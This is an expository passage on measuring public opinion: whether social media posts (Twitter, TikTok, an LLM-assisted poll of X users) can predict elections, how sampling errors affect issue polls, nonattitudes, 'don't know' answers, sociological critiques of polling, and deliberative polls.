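A forecaster therefore can't correct a poll by subtracting the error from the last election. Polls overstated Democrats by 2.7 points in 2024. Subtracting that from the final 2026 average of 8.9 points would have produced a forecast of 6.2 points and increased the error from 4.7 points to 7.4.

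## Can social media posts predict elections or track opinion?

Posts are cheaper to collect than poll answers and appear within seconds of an event. If they measured support accurately despite coming from an unrepresentative group, they could replace many polls. Two papers from the same 2010 conference suggested that they might.

### Two hopeful results

In *Predicting Elections with Twitter*, Tumasjan, Sprenger and colleagues (2010) studied the German federal election of September 27, 2009. They collected 104,003 tweets, posted between August 13 and September 19, that named one of six parties or their prominent politicians. Each party's share of party mentions was close to its share of the votes cast for those six parties. The average absolute error was 1.65 percentage points, which they considered close to the accuracy of the final polls. This was surprising because 4% of the users wrote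 more than 40% of the tweets.

*From Tweets to Polls* (O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2010) tested whether tweets could track opinion over time. The researchers started with a billion tweets posted in 2008 and 2009 and selected those containing a topic word, such as "jobs" for confidence in the economy. They counted a tweet as positive if it contained any of about 1,600 positive words, and as negative if it contained any of about 1,200 negative words. Each day's score was the number of positive tweets divided by the number of negative ones. The scores fluctuated from day to day, so the researchers averaged them over 15 days before comparing them with polls. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the tweet scores and polls rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated.

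| Word in the tweets | Poll | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "jobs" | Confidence in the economy, 2008–2009 | 0.73 |
| "job" | Confidence in the economy, 2008–2009 | 0.10 |
| "economy" | Confidence in the economy, 2008–2009 | 0.07 |
| "obama" | Approval of President Obama, 2009 | 0.73 |
| "obama" | Support for Obama in election polls, 2008 | −0.08 |

A researcher who happened to choose "economy" instead of "jobs" would have concluded that tweets were useless. The correlation with Obama's approval is also weaker evidence than it looks, because his approval declined fairly steadily during 2009, and any two series that decline steadily over the same year are strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated.

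A stricter test is whether tweets add anything to what polls already show. O'Connor and colleagues used tweets to forecast confidence in the economy a month ahead, and the forecasts correlated with the actual poll results at 0.775. Forecasts from earlier poll results did slightly better, at 0.804, and combining the two raised the correlation only to 0.810.

### How the Pirate Party won in Germany

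In *Why the Pirate Party Won the German Election of 2009*, Jungherr, Jürgens and Schoen (2011) repeated the German study with tweets they had collected themselves. They found a similar average error, 1.51 points, for the same parties and dates. They then added the Pirate Party, which had many supporters online and few elsewhere.

| | Share of vote, six parties | Share of mentions, Tumasjan and colleagues | Share of vote, seven parties | Share of mentions, Jungherr and colleagues |
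|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian Democrats (CDU) | 29.0% | 30.1% | 28.4% | 18.6% |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | 24.5% | 26.6% | 24.0% | 14.7% |
| Free Democrats (FDP) | 15.5% | 17.3% | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| The Left | 12.7% | 12.4% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Greens | 11.3% | 8.0% | 11.1% | 9.3% |
| Christian Social Union (CSU) | 6.9% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| Pirate Party | – | – | 2.1% | 34.8% |
| Average absolute error | – | 1.65 points | – | Over 9 points |

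People knew largely from polls that the Pirates had no chance of entering parliament, so leaving the party out for that reason would make the method depend on the polls it was supposed to complement.

The forecast's accuracy also depended on which dates were counted. When Jungherr and colleagues used the original six parties but counted tweets up to election day, the average error rose from 1.51 to 2.13 points. When they counted only tweets from September 17–19, it was 3.34. Polls usually become more accurate as an election approaches, but including tweets up to election day made this forecast less accurate.

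### Predictions made after the vote

The German study did not explain its choice of parties and dates, and it was published after the election. Gayo-Avello (2012), in *I Wanted to Predict Elections with Twitter*, reviewed the field and found no paper that had predicted a future result. Every paper showed only that tweets could have predicted an election that was already over. A researcher who can choose among five ways of counting tweets, five periods and two sets of parties has 50 possible forecasts, and one of them will probably be close to the result by luck. Researchers also rarely publish failed forecasts.

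Gayo-Avello's second criticism was that researchers compared their forecasts with chance instead of with a simple alternative, such as predicting that the incumbent will win. If incumbents win 85% of races, a method that names the right winner 80% of the time is less accurate than always picking the incumbent. One study that Gayo-Avello reviewed did make this kind of comparison for the 2010 US elections. A model that used information such as party and incumbency was right 81% of the time, and adding Twitter data raised this to 88%. However, the model predicted only who would win, not by how much.

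Third, most papers did not adjust for who was tweeting. When Gayo-Avello applied simple methods to tweets from the 2008 presidential campaign, the methods predicted that Obama would win every state, including Texas. Young people from cities, who strongly favored Obama, had written a disproportionate share of the tweets. In a longer review, *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data* (2012), Gayo-Avello concluded that the evidence did not support replacing polls with tweets.

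### Unrepresentative users, unclear posts and attention

Even a forecast published in advance and compared fairly would face three problems. The people who post may differ from those who vote. A post may not express a voting intention or an opinion, since its author may be sharing news, making a joke or complaining about a party they still intend to support. Counting mentions measures attention, which a party can get from critics as well as supporters.

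*Social Data* (2019), a review of research that uses online data, applies the term "external validity" to whether findings hold beyond the people studied. Whether a count of posts measures support at all is a question of construct validity. If the count doesn't measure support, a more representative sample of users won't fix the problem.

Suppose 1,000 users represent the public perfectly, and 200 of them support a new party while 800 support an old one. Fifty of the new party's supporters post in its favor. Among the old party's supporters, 100 post praise for their own party and 150 post attacks on the new one.

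| Measure | New party's share |
|---|---|
| Supporters among all users | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| All mentions of a party | 200 of 300 (67%) |
| Favorable posts only | 50 of 150 (33%) |

Separating praise from criticism removes most of the error. The new party's share is still 13 points too high because its supporters were twice as likely to post in its favor. Weighting the users wouldn't help because they already match the public.

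Something similar happened on TikTok before Germany's February 2025 election. In *#bundestagswahl*, Kinast and Marquart counted party hashtags in nearly 48,000 videos. The hashtag of the right-wing Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) was the most common on every day of the campaign. On election day it appeared almost three times as often as the next party's, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election*. But the AfD won 20.8% of the vote, less than the 28.6% won by the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU (Federal Returning Officer, 2025). Ordinary users had posted most of the videos about the AfD, some supporting the party and others criticizing it.

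Attention does sometimes rise with support. By the 2025 German federal election, the AfD's vote had doubled since 2021, and The Left's had grown from 4.9% to 8.8%. *Content Flows between Talkshows and TikTok in the 2025 German Federal Election* (Snurb, 2025), a set of conference notes, reports that engagement with The Left's TikTok posts was somewhat correlated with its support late in the campaign. But the Pirates got a great deal of attention in 2009 and very few votes, and a forecaster can't tell in advance whether the attention a party gets reflects support.

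### Attempts to correct the data

Researchers have tried to infer traits such as age and sex so that they can weight social media users as pollsters weight respondents. In early studies, they guessed sex from first names, ethnicity from surnames and location from users' profiles. Wrong guesses do little harm unless the errors are related to users' opinions, in which case they can introduce a new bias.

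Researchers can also match accounts to voter files by name and location, which leaves them less to guess about users. Following the same matched users over time helps to distinguish people changing their minds from different people posting. However, matching works only for users who give their real name and whose name is distinctive enough to match one record. Matched users who never post about politics still provide no opinion.

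Researchers have also tried to interpret posts more accurately. Word lists measure sentiment, or whether a post sounds positive or negative, while stance classification sorts posts by which side the author is on. For example, "I'm heartbroken that Smith lost" sounds negative but supports Smith. Word lists also make cruder mistakes when a word has more than one meaning. The list O'Connor and colleagues used treated "will" as positive, as in "good will," so it counted thousands of tweets about the future as positive. A language model can use the rest of a post, or the person's earlier posts, to work out what the person means.

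### A forecast from X in 2024

Cerina (2025), in *PoSSUM*, combined several of these corrections in five polls of X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An earlier paper, *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (2023), had applied a similar method to the 2020 election after it was over. This time, Cerina published the polls during the campaign, as Gayo-Avello had recommended. The method had four steps:

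1. Search for recent posts. Half of the search looked for the candidates' names and half for trending topics, in order to find people who seldom discuss politics.
2. Have a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, remove organizations, bots and people outside the United States. The model also estimated each user's sex, age, income, ethnicity and 2020 vote, and Cerina set quotas for these traits.
3. Give the model each user's profile and recent posts and ask how that person would probably vote.
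4. Use MRP to estimate the result in each state.

The model's training had ended in October 2023, so its training data could not have included the election result. The final poll, from October 17–26, covered about 1,050 users. It predicted the winner correctly in the District of Columbia and every state except Nevada.

Most states were easy to predict, so the table compares that record with two forecasts that anyone could have made without social media. One assumes that every state repeats its 2020 result. The other adds the national swing shown by the polls to each state's 2020 result. Biden won by 4.5 points in 2020, and late national polls had Harris ahead by about 1, a swing of about 3.5 points toward Trump. The typical errors are errors in the predicted lead, and the figures for the two simple forecasts are approximate.

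| | Correct winners | Typical error, all states | Typical error, seven swing states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll of X users | 50 of 51 | 7.3 points | 3 points |
| Same result as in 2020 | 45 of 51 | 5 points | 4 points |
| 2020 result plus swing in national polls | 51 of 51 | 2.5 points | 1.6 points |

In the swing states, the poll of X users did better than the assumption of no change, but across the country it did worse. Simply adding the swing in the national polls did better on every measure. Cerina's method also used the 2020 results, both in its statistical model and in some of its instructions to GPT-4o. The largest errors were in states where one party dominates, a common weakness of MRP.

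The method does better in Cerina's comparison with individual pollsters. In the states each pollster covered, the method's typical error was 1.1 points smaller than YouGov's and 0.5 points smaller than that of the *New York Times* and Siena, but 2.2 points larger than AtlasIntel's. The comparison used each pollster's latest poll in a state, going back as far as late July. Some of those polls may have been much older than Cerina's, which would have disadvantaged the pollsters.

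The method almost entirely missed Hispanic voters' shift toward Trump, estimating a change of 1.1 points in the lead, compared with 18.9 in an average of ordinary polls. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o labeled some right-leaning Hispanic users as white. If 40 of 100 Hispanic users supported Trump and the model labeled 20 of those 40 as white, only 20 of the 80 users still labeled Hispanic would support him. His support among Hispanic users would then appear to be 25% instead of 40%, even if the group were given its correct weight.

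The model may also have relied on outdated knowledge. A combined analysis of all five polls overstated support for the independent Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by an average of 3.6 points per state. Kennedy was polling well when GPT-4o's training ended, before he endorsed Trump. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

Whether the method can track changes in opinion remains unclear. Cerina compared the five polls with averages of ordinary polls from the same dates and found the results inconclusive, because there were too few polls and each had a small sample.

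### What posts can show better than polls

Posts are good evidence of what people are paying attention to. In O'Connor and colleagues' data, a topic such as Obama or jobs usually appeared in 0.1% to 0.5% of each day's tweets. On November 5, 2008, the day after the presidential election, nearly 15% mentioned Obama. Pollsters could have asked people what they were thinking about, but they could not have followed such a change hour by hour.

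Posts also show which arguments people use. Pollsters have to choose their questions in advance, and respondents mostly choose from a list of answers. *Love, Loathing, and Loyalty* (Rodeck, Revers and Meyer, 2026) examined more than 20,000 political TikTok videos from before the 2025 German election, and nearly 2 million comments on them, to see how people expressed support for parties or rejected them. The comments can't show how common each reaction was among voters, but a pollster could turn the main arguments into questions and ask a representative sample. Researchers can also use old posts to study reactions to an event that no pollster asked about at the time.

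Social media posts are also suitable for studying small, active groups. A poll of 1,000 German voters in 2009 would have included only about 20 Pirate Party supporters, too few to say much about them. Jungherr and colleagues collected tens of thousands of mentions of the party. A movement's activists can differ from the general public without biasing a study of what those activists want and how they organize.

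For all of these purposes, researchers still need to check who is posting. Gayo-Avello describes a smear campaign against Martha Coakley, a Democratic candidate in Massachusetts, in which a Republican group used fake Twitter accounts to message selected users, hoping they would pass the messages on. In a simple count of tweets, such a campaign could look like a sudden rise in public interest.

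## Do polls on issues capture what citizens think?

Researchers can't check polls on issues the way they check election polls, because there is no official count of how many citizens want a larger government or think immigration strengthens the country. They can still estimate how much a known fault in a sample, such as too few Republicans, would change the answers. An older dispute is over whether the answers are opinions at all, and whether adding them up gives the views of the public.

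### How an error in the vote affects other questions

After polls overstated Joe Biden's lead in 2020, Pew Research Center's *What 2020's Election Poll Errors Tell Us About the Accuracy of Issue Polling* (2021) tested how much the same error would distort polls on issues. Pew took 48 questions from nine surveys of its panel that year, on subjects such as health care, immigration and race. Panel members had told Pew after the election whether and how they voted, so Pew could weight the same answers once to match the correct balance of voters and once to match the largest Biden lead in any major news organization's national poll from the last two weeks of the campaign.

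| | Balanced version | Tilted version |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's lead among voters | 4.4 points | 12 points |
| Democrats' lead in party affiliation among nonvoters | 0 points | 10 points |
| Approved of Donald Trump's performance | 39% | 36% |
| Said people not seeing racism where it exists was the bigger problem | 54% | 57% |
| Said the US had controlled the coronavirus as much as it could | 38% | 35% |

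The three opinions in the table moved the most. Across all 198 possible answers to the 48 questions, the average change was less than 1 point.

The changes are small because a lead can move a long way when few respondents change. Replacing 1% of voters, all Biden supporters, with Trump supporters cuts Biden's lead by 2 points. Cutting it from 12 points to 4.4 therefore means replacing 3.8% of voters, or 38 in 1,000. The effect on any other question is:

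change in an opinion = share of respondents replaced × difference in that opinion between the two groups

If every Biden voter held an opinion and no Trump voter did, the correction would lower support for that opinion among voters by 3.8 points. Real differences on issues are smaller. In Pew's data, 24% of Trump voters thought the federal government was responsible for making sure all Americans had health coverage. If 88% of Biden voters agreed, the difference would be 64 points, and the correction would lower support among voters by 0.038 × 64, or 2.4 points. Nonvoters are less divided, with 78% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans agreeing. Turning a 10-point Democratic lead among nonvoters into a tie shifts 5% of them from Democratic to Republican, which lowers their support by about 1.2 points. Nonvoters were 37% of respondents, so support in the whole sample would fall by about 2 points.

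By the same arithmetic, the error of almost 5 points in the 2026 House polls could shift a poll's estimate of opinion on an issue by at most about 2.4 points. The effect was probably smaller, because much of that error seems to have come from misjudging who would vote, and a poll of all adults doesn't need to predict turnout.

Pew argues that errors of a few points seldom matter in issue polls, which are usually meant to show whether a large majority or a small minority holds a view. This is true of lopsided questions, but when the public is almost evenly divided, a 3-point error can make the minority view look like the majority view.

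A more serious limitation is that the simulation changes only the number of supporters on each side. It assumes that the Trump voters who answer polls think like those who don't, which Pew acknowledges it can't be sure of. In Michael Bailey's 2019 experiment, the selection model put Republican support for the 2017 tax cuts 16 points lower than ordinary weighting did. If Republicans are half of the public, an error of that size among them shifts the national figure by 8 points, more than twice the largest change in Pew's simulation. Interviewing Republicans with unrepresentative views could therefore distort issue polls much more than interviewing too few Republicans, which has little effect on most of these polls.

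### Overstated volunteering and political interest

Polls are least accurate on habits, such as volunteering, that make people more likely to answer surveys. In Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Representativeness of Public Opinion Surveys* (2012), 55% of respondents to a telephone poll said they had volunteered for an organization in the past year, compared with 27% in the government's Current Population Survey. Online polls can also overstate participation. In online samples that Pew examined in 2016, an average of 13% said they took part in a service or civic association, about double the benchmark of 6%.

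Some of those respondents may have exaggerated. To rule this out, Pew looked up the households it had called in 2012, including those that had not answered, in two commercial databases:

| Household characteristic in the databases | Households that answered | Households that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Voted in the 2010 congressional elections | 54% | 44% |
| Interested in community affairs and charities | 43% | 33% |
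| Interested in religion or inspirational topics | 29% | 22% |
| Republican | 31% | 30% |
| Democratic | 44% | 44% |

Exaggeration can't explain these gaps, because the information did not come from the respondents. But the comparison covers only landline telephones, and the equal party figures date from before polls began consistently underrepresenting Trump's supporters.

Weighting a sample to match census demographics still leaves too many people who do volunteer work in it. *How Social Processes Distort Measurement* (Abraham, Helms and Presser, 2009) found that volunteers are more likely to answer surveys, even within demographic groups. A pollster can weight on volunteering directly, as Pew does for its panel, but this requires a trustworthy official figure, which doesn't exist for most forms of engagement.

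Pew also tried to reach less engaged people. For *How Americans Are Engaged With News, Politics, Religion and Civic Life* (Shearer, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it spent almost five months in 2025 surveying 5,393 adults sampled by postal address. Pew Research Center's *How we measured Americans' engagement in public life* explains that people could answer online, on paper or by telephone, and that Pew followed up several times with those who did not reply. Pew reports a response rate of 28%, compared with a cumulative rate of 3% for a survey of its panel that September. About three in ten adults said they had volunteered, close to the U.S. Census Bureau's (2025) figure of 28.3% of people aged 16 and over in 2022–23. This match is weaker evidence of a balanced sample if Pew also weighted the results by volunteering.

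Shearer and colleagues sorted the respondents into four groups by their activities. The most active, whom they call Mobilizers, are 9% of adults. Of these, 77% had volunteered, 65% had contacted an elected representative, and 57% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, while 41% were Republicans or leaned Republican. The least active, the Outsiders, are 31% of adults. They take little part in anything and are fairly evenly split between the parties.

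Suppose joiners answer a poll more often than other people, so that Mobilizers make up 18% of the sample instead of 9%. If 30% of all adults volunteer, the poll would show about 35%. If the rest of the public is evenly split by party, the Democrats' lead in party affiliation would rise by only about 1.4 points. But Mobilizers in both parties are more ideological than other members, so the poll would exaggerate how conservative Republicans are and how liberal Democrats are.

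Polls may also mismeasure trust in the news. Pew Research Center found that the least engaged people tend to trust news organizations less than others do. If they are also less likely to answer surveys, ordinary polls overstate trust in the news. The size of any error is unknown because there is no official figure for trust to compare the polls with.

### Opinions made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse doubted that many of the answers to a poll would mean much, even if it reached a perfect cross-section of citizens. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960.

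Converse reasoned that people with a real opinion should give the same answer two years later unless something has changed their minds. If many people were gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should agree less than answers two years apart. Many people did change their answers, but answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, Converse concluded that a small minority held a firm opinion and almost everyone else answered as if at random. Researchers call such answers nonattitudes.

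Suppose that 200 of 1,000 respondents have an opinion on a law, with 140 in favor and 60 against, and that the other 800 choose an answer at random. The poll will show about 54% support, while support among people with an opinion is 70%. If the pollster asks the same people again in two years, about 400 will give a different answer, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Christopher Achen offered a different explanation in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He assumed that people have stable positions but that survey questions measure them badly. The question above covers both power and housing and doesn't specify how large a role the government might keep, so someone with a moderate view might agree with it 60% of the time. That person would give different answers on two occasions 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) without changing their view.

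A simplified version of the calculation separates poor measurement from real change:

correlation between two surveys = reliability of the question × stability of people's true positions

Suppose answers correlate at 0.36 over two years and 0.34 over four. If true positions change at a steady rate, their stability over four years is the square of their stability over two. Dividing 0.34 by 0.36 gives a two-year stability of 0.94, so people hardly changed their positions. Dividing 0.36 by 0.94 gives a reliability of 0.38, so most of the variation in answers was noise.

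Converse and Achen explain the same pattern in different ways, and the correlations alone can't show who is right. Achen's best evidence is that the noise was almost as great among educated and politically interested people, who ought to have had opinions. In Converse's favor, the same respondents reported their party affiliation much more consistently, so they could give steady answers about something that mattered to them, although the party question was also much clearer. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 study of the same survey, rejected the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes, arguing that people's answers can vary somewhat even when they have a true attitude.

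The dispute matters less for the national percentage than for individuals. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argue that random errors largely cancel out when pollsters add up many answers. They don't always cancel completely. In the example of the law, random answers cut the leading side's support from 70% to 54%, though it stayed ahead.

Pollsters can also ask several questions on the same subject and average the answers. If each answer has a reliability of 0.38 and the errors are independent, the average of ten answers has a reliability of about 0.86. Averaging works well if Achen is right that people hold stable opinions that questions measure imprecisely, but less well if Converse is right that many people have no opinion to measure.

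### People who say "don't know"

To avoid made-up answers, pollsters can let respondents say they don't know. Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024), argue that leaving out this option produces more random answers when people have little information, particularly from the least knowledgeable. They tested the option's effect by asking two randomly assigned groups of Americans the same questions and offering "don't know" to only one group.

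Offering a "don't know" option can bias a poll's results if the people who choose it have different views from the other respondents. Suppose 450 of 1,000 respondents support a policy, 350 oppose it and 200 say they don't know. Leaving out the 200 puts support at 56%. If 140 of them oppose the policy and 60 support it, support among all 1,000 is 51%.

In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (1999), the political scientist Adam Berinsky studied a 1992 survey about government efforts to integrate schools. Berinsky compared people who gave an opinion with those who did not, and used statistical models to estimate what the second group would have said. The results suggested that some opponents of integration had said "don't know" because they considered their view socially unacceptable, and that the published figures therefore overstated support.

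Such models depend on assumptions that researchers can't test with the survey alone, so Berinsky applied the same method to New York's 1989 mayoral election, in which David Dinkins became the city's first Black mayor. Polls had given Dinkins a comfortable lead, but he won narrowly. The model's estimate was closer to the result than the polls were. This supports the method, but one election about a candidate's race can't show that the correction is right for school policy. It also doesn't mean that people lie about most issues. The tests for "shy" Trump voters found little concealment.

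People also say "don't know" for reasons other than embarrassment. In *Silent Voices* (2004), Berinsky calls the loss of preferences from everyone who gives this answer "exclusion bias." *Willingness to State an Opinion* links the answer to social class and reports that people who say "don't know" more often to political questions also vote less, even after accounting for other predictors of voting. Polls and elections may therefore miss the same people.

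### Should every opinion count equally?

Some sociologists have objected to polling even when everyone answers sincerely. Herbert Blumer published the best-known early version of this objection in 1948 and reprinted it in *Symbolic Interactionism* (1969). He saw society as made up of organized groups, such as unions, businesses and churches, which differ greatly in influence. Officials have to consider who holds an opinion, how strongly, and how much support that person can gather. An opinion affects policy only if it reaches officials through this process. A poll separates people from their groups and counts each person once, so in his view it doesn't measure the public opinion that operates in society. He made an exception for elections, where each vote does count once.

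In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu rejected three assumptions he attributed to pollsters: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have equal value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

Bourdieu challenged the assumption that everyone can have an opinion by pointing to people who did not answer questions in French surveys. Women left more questions unanswered than men, and the gap widened as the questions became more political. The gap between more and less educated people widened when questions required knowledge. Nonresponse differed only slightly between classes on moral questions, such as whether to punish children. Bourdieu thought that less educated people had views but had not put them into the political terms that pollsters used. Someone might treat a question about school discipline as a moral one, and the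 pollster would then report the answer as a political position.

Bourdieu's team searched the files of French polling institutes and found more than 200 questions about education asked since the student protests of May 1968, but fewer than 20 from 1960 to 1963. Pollsters had often asked whether politics should be introduced into secondary schools, but very rarely whether teaching methods should change. Bourdieu concluded that polls covered what concerned people in power, who could then claim that the public was on their side.

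The political scientist Sidney Verba gave the main democratic reply in *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996). He argued that officials in a democracy should give equal consideration to every citizen's needs and preferences, but can't consider needs they don't know about. Officials learn about these needs largely from people who write letters, give money, join campaigns or protest, all of which take time, money or skill. People have these resources in unequal amounts, so officials get a picture biased toward the well-off. Verba argued that a survey of a random sample comes closer to giving everyone an equal voice, because answering takes almost no resources and the pollster chooses whom to ask.

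Verba's evidence came from a large survey of political activity. People who received welfare for poor families were more than twice as likely as those who received Social Security, the public pension, to report serious trouble meeting basic needs. But Social Security recipients were three times as likely to have been politically active about their program and eight times as likely to belong to an organization concerned with it. An official who listened only to active citizens would hear much more from the group in less need.

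Verba accepted part of Blumer's case and thought officials could reasonably give intense opinions extra weight. In the same survey, twice as many people took the strongest position for abortion rights as took the strongest position against them, but the issue accounted for 58% of the opponents' political activity, compared with 11% of the supporters'. People who stay silent because they don't care have less claim to attention than people who stay silent because they lack money or skills, and a survey can help tell the two groups apart.

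Verba also conceded much of what Bourdieu said about poll questions. He accepted that pollsters choose the subjects, that polls cost money, that rich interests can publish only the results they like, and that many answers about complicated policies are poorly formed. But people know better than anyone whether they had trouble paying for food last year, so Bourdieu's first objection is weak against questions about their own lives.

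Blumer and Verba disagree partly because they want to know different things. As Blumer argued, a poll that counts everyone equally is a poor guide to what a government will do. But it is the right way to find out how many citizens hold a view, including those the government ignores. Bourdieu's point about the choice of questions applies to both uses, since even a perfect sample can't reveal a concern that nobody asked about.

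Verba's argument is weakest today in its premise that poll respondents don't select themselves. When Verba wrote, 25% to 30% of people refused to take the leading academic surveys. In a typical American poll now, about 98% or more don't answer, and those who do are more civically active. Polls therefore share some of the bias that Verba hoped they would correct. They are still probably less biased than letters to officials, because pollsters seek people out and can weight their answers by education and age.

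### What people would think after discussion

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, designed the deliberative poll to deal with poorly formed opinions. Organizers first survey a random sample, then invite its members to meet for several days. Participants receive briefing materials that people on different sides have reviewed, discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator, and question experts and politicians. They then answer the original questions again. The change shows how opinion might shift if the whole public had the same chance to learn and talk.

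In September 2019, Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. Before the event, 79% of the Republicans said undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to live and work permanently in the United States. Afterwards, 40% did. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared participants with a control group that answered the questions without attending. The control group's views changed much less, so news events that week can't account for most of the shift.

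The main objection to deliberative polls is that participants no longer resemble the public once they have spent days studying the issues. Other Republicans had not heard the same arguments, so a candidate who relied on the 40% figure would have badly misjudged them. Fishkin regards this difference as the purpose of the method, which is to recommend what officials should consider, not to describe or predict what people think now. That answer is reasonable, but it means a deliberative poll can't replace an ordinary one.

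The method also depends on who attends. A weekend away demands much more than a short questionnaire, so people who dislike politics or can't leave work or children are likely to stay at home, even if the organizers pay for travel. Researchers can compare those who attend with those who decline, because both answered the first survey, but they can't find out how attending would have changed the views of those who declined. Deliberation helps participants answer the questions, but they have little say in what is asked because the organizers choose the issues and proposals.
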